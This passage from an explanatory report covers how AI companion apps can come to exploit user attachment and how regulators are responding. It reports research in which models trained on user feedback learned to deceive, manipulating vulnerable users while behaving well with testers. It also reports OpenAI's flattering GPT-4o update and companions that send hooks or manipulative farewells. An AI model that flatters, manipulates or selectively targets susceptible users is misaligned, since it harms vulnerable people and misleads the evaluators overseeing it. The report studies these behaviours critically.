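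Earlier studies cited by Shen and colleagues suggest that people with attachment anxiety, who worry that others will abandon them, are more prone to problematic use, as are people with low self-esteem. An AI that always answers might suit them particularly well. However, Shen and colleagues also suggest that intense use could lower self-esteem, so the habit might cause part of the vulnerability. Experiments have not settled the matter, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues was inconclusive about vulnerable groups.

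### What caution costs

A person who avoids AI companions altogether also gives up whatever help they provide. In Chen and Hiniker's *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), even participants with friends or access to professional care had reasons not to use that support, such as not wanting to be the friend who always has problems. A woman with depression and anxiety said her friends preferred her cheerful, so she was honest with Claude instead. If she had stopped using Claude, she might have confided in a friend or in no one.

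Users can also lose a companion because someone else cuts off their access. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase a user who had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Others supported a ban on sexual content for young users but objected to losing comfort and creative play along with it. An abrupt cutoff may protect a teenager from one danger while removing a way of coping before they have another.

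General suspicion of AI messages may also lead people to discount human ones. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people found a supposedly human reply less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. AI had in fact written all the replies, but a mistaken suspicion would presumably spoil a friend's message in the same way. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that words may start to feel hollow as people assume every message is AI-generated.

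Labels on people's own messages have a milder effect. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, gave 399 people fictional scenarios and found that they treated a message labeled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character. The sender then gets less credit for a thoughtful apology, but the label did not necessarily make participants think worse of the sender.

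Doubting a sincere message from a person resembles a recognition error, in which a host bird throws out its own egg. Suppose that AI wrote 10 of the 100 comforting messages a person receives. If the person suspects 80% of the AI messages but also 20% of the human ones, they will doubt 8 messages from AI and 18 from people, so more than two-thirds of the messages they doubt will be sincere. As with egg rejection, stricter judgment makes more sense as the share of imitations rises. Unlike a warbler, which can't recover an egg it has ejected, a person who doubts a friend's message can call and ask.

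## How fast companion products and the rules on them change

Companies update their companion products every few weeks or months, so a user who learns to see through one version may soon be talking to another. Laws and company rules can protect many people at once, including those who have noticed nothing wrong, but most of these rules take longer to change than the products do.

### How a product can come to exploit attachment by accident

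A company can end up with a manipulative companion without anyone deciding to build one. It only has to repeat four ordinary steps:

1. Record how users react to replies, for example whether they give a high rating, write back or return the next day.
2. Train a model on those reactions, or use them to choose between versions.
3. Release the version that scores best.
4. Collect reactions to that version and start again.

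None of these steps is explicitly about loneliness or attachment. But if people keep typing when a character sounds hurt, the process will favor characters that sound hurt, even if nobody at the company notices. Natural selection favored the cuckoo chick's rapid calls in much the same way.

Chai, one of the apps in the farewell audit, published a detailed account of such a process. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used data from 50 million partial conversations on the app to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user asked for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

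In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

Choosing among drafts can change what users see even if the chatbot itself stays the same. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a hook, such as an unfinished hint, and that the reward model always prefers a draft with one. With four drafts per message, the share of sent replies that contain a hook is

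1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If the company then trains the chatbot on the replies it sent, about 34% of new drafts will contain a hook, and the share of sent replies with one will rise to 1 − 0.66⁴ ≈ 81%. A real reward model would select hooks less consistently, so the share would rise more slowly. Irvine and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot, but they planned to retrain both models repeatedly on new conversations.

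Conversations may have grown longer only because the replies became more interesting. In the farewell audit two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that sent any, so a history of training for engagement does not reliably predict such replies.

More recent evidence suggests which messages a reward model of this kind might score highly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed the chats of people who often talked to chatbots at length. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people in a romantic conversation may have planned to stay anyway. But a reward model also learns from correlations,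 so it could score romantic messages highly even if they didn't make people stay longer.

Companies also add some features deliberately. Rauh and colleagues found slot-machine games in Linky. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters whenever they closed it.

### Training that targets susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested what happens when a model learns directly from its users' approval. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward, with simulated users providing the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while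 behaving appropriately with everyone else.

This makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who tries 50 random user profiles has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing them all and could then conclude that the model is safe. Bronze-cuckoo chicks likewise try several calls and keep the ones that get their particular hosts to feed them.

The experiment used simulated users and rewarded the model for their approval rather than their attachment. The results show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common that manipulation is in commercial products.

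### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

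A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

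OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Kirk and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about first impressions of warm AI.

The episode shows that user ratings can push a product in a direction its developer did not want, and that the developer can reverse the change within days of noticing it. Flattery was fairly easy to notice, but a gradual increase in attachment would be harder to spot. At the time, OpenAI was studying emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not cover it.

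### Relationship-seeking in 100 models

Kirk and colleagues also measured whether AI models in general had become more relationship-seeking. They sent 100 test prompts to each of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

The trend is clear, but its cause is uncertain and could be training on user ratings or a deliberate choice to make assistants friendlier. A single AI judge assigned all the scores, and the data do not cover models released since 2025.

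If companies are selecting for appeal, the rise in warmth should eventually slow, because appeal peaked at moderate warmth in the trial. Attachment also peaked there, so models would settle near the level of warmth at which people became most attached.

### Product cycles compared with lawmaking

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures cited by Rauh and colleagues. Individual products also change faster than laws do.

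| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Chai's first test of a new reward model | 12 hours or more |
| Chai's test of user retention | 30 days |
| Average time between major GPT-4o updates, May 2024 to April 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| China's rules on human-like AI, from draft to taking effect | About 6½ months |
| California's SB 1119, from introduction to signing | Just under 7 months |
| California's SB 243, from introduction to taking effect | About 12 months |

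At OpenAI's pace, a company could release about five major updates in the year SB 243 took to become binding. A year is still fast for legislation, and far faster than a gene for egg rejection usually spreads. The delay matters most for rules about a specific feature, because a company may have replaced the feature by the time the rule applies. A rule about an outcome, such as emotional dependence, stays relevant for longer but is harder to enforce because someone has to measure the outcome.

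### The rules as of December 2026

| Measure | Date | What it targets | Enforcement | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's action against Replika | Order in 2023, fine in 2025 | Sexual content shown to children, use of personal data | Order and fine | Abrupt change to companions |
| EU AI Act | Bans apply from February 2025 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No known penalty for a companion app | Depends on how regulators apply it |
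| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | September 2025 | Risks to children | Gathers information only | None directly |
| New York's companion law | In force November 2025 | Forgetting that the companion is AI, talk of suicide | State can seek penalties | Interruptions, monitoring of chats |
| California's SB 243 | In force January 2026 | As in New York, plus long sessions and sexual content for minors | Users can sue | Interruptions, monitoring of chats |
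| China's rules on human-like AI | In force July 2026 | Emotional dependence, virtual partners for minors | Providers are liable | Identification, loss of access for minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Long sessions by minors, self-harm | Too recent to judge | Less privacy from parents |
| Character.AI's limits for minors | November 2025 | Open-ended chats | Voluntary | Loss of companions |

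No published study seems to have tested whether any of these measures makes people safer or less attached. The best-studied consequence is the grief of Replika users after the company removed erotic roleplay in response to Italy's order.

### California and New York

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). The law requires companies to have procedures for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. CalMatters (2025) describes this as a requirement to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thoughts. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also periodically remind the user that the chatbot is AI and to take a break, and they must prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material.

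The law excludes some products based partly on the signals they give. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the law does not cover a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship across conversations nor tends to produce an emotional response in the user.

The law firm Perkins Coie notes that users can sue companies under SB 243. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures won't measure whether the referrals helped anyone.

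New York's law, S-3008C, came into force slightly earlier and requires similar procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, as well as regular reminders that the companion is not human. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law with protections specifically for minors. Both laws rely partly on reminders, but an AI label made no meaningful difference in the large UK experiment on persuasion.

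SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, goes further. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable.

The time limit may work better than a reminder because it does not depend on the user recognizing manipulation. Parental alerts are a harder trade-off. They could save a life, but some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they do not want their parents to know, and with alerts in place they might stop confiding in anyone.

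### Italy, the European Union and the US inquiry

One country's decision can affect users everywhere. Replika changed its characters worldwide after an Italian order that covered only Italians' data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority also fined the app's developer €5 million over its use of personal data and its lack of effective age checks. Neither decision was about attachment itself.

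The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as youth or disability, in ways that distort their behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A manipulative farewell could count as manipulation that distorts behavior, but less than two extra minutes of conversation would hardly count as significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of serious effects on particular users, since the trials so far have found no large average harm.

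The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in September 2025 by asking several AI companies about risks to children, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The inquiry does not require companies to change their products, but it could provide evidence that outside researchers cannot get, such as how companies measure engagement.

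### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules address attachment most directly. A draft published in late December 2025 targeted addiction and other psychological harms from AI that interacts emotionally with people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie notes that the effect will depend on whether the rules cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. Five government bodies issued the final version on April 10, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency among the risks those bodies identified. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual companions or romantic partners to minors.

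To keep minors out, a company has to check who its users are, because some children lie about their age. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists a user identification requirement, which could deter adults who confide in a chatbot because they feel anonymous. Any rule based on age has some version of this problem.

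The rules relieved some parents who were worried about their small children using companions, according to an article in Just Security. The article argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. Adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed separation distress, which gives this argument some support. But without measurable harm to adults' wellbeing, restricting them is harder to justify than giving them better information.

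### Character.AI's voluntary limits and the sale of its chats

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. With the company in bankruptcy, states are concerned that these limits are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

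The sale also puts users' privacy at risk. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to sell the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

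Character.AI's auction was due to take place seven weeks after the company filed for bankruptcy. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer worth over $32 million. The bidder had existed for less than three weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge had required Character.AI to reveal who was behind the bidder, and that it was an investment firm called Octave Advisors. Character.AI says the new owner is committed to its safety standards. A court hearing on the sale was still to come in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

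If the court approves the sale, a new owner gets users' private conversations. The platform may close if the sale is blocked, and attached users would then lose their companions. Selling the app without the chat histories would protect privacy, but the companions would presumably have no record of past conversations with their users.

### Objections from industry and users

According to ArcaMax, the industry group TechNet opposed SB 243, and Common Sense Media and another child safety group withdrew their support because they thought its exemptions favored companies. Common Sense Media's founder called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger". The child safety groups preferred AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversation. Newsom vetoed it (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

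SB 1119 had wider support. OpenAI backed it, saying that it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a different law signed the same day, which restricts "addictive" social media features for users under 16. It argued that the law's broad definition would cut young people off from essential information and experiences. A broad ban on companion chatbots could have a similar effect, and some young users have already complained of losing a way to cope when an app shut them out.

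### Rules that change the exploiter

A law can require a company to stop sending a signal, while a host bird can defend only its own nest. The company can comply and stay in business, but a cuckoo chick would starve if it stopped begging. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that manipulative farewells are a design choice rather than an unavoidable part of AI companionship, because the wellness app Flourish doesn't use them.

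Regulators have already forced changes in other businesses that profit from people's wish for relationships. Chen and Hiniker describe a US order that restricted deceptive advertising by the dating company Match Group, which had used messages such as "someone likes you" to sell subscriptions. In response to a British law, the dating app Bumble began detecting and blurring nude images automatically, so users no longer had to deal with them first. Chen and Hiniker suggest that such fixes are harder to design when a product exploits the effort people put into a relationship, because users experience that effort as normal.

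Companies can also adapt to a rule and keep the benefit it was meant to remove. If a law banned characters from begging users to stay, a company could switch to hints. In the farewell experiment, hints kept people in the conversation longer and caused less resentment. The company would not have to make this switch on purpose, because a reward model trained on conversation length would favor whichever permitted reply kept users talking longest.

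A rule could address this by changing what companies train for. For example, it could bar them from counting messages sent after a goodbye as a success, or require them to check how users feel about a new version after a month as well as on the first day. Regulators would need access to companies' training methods and test results to enforce it. They would also have to choose the new measure carefully, because companies would then select for that instead.
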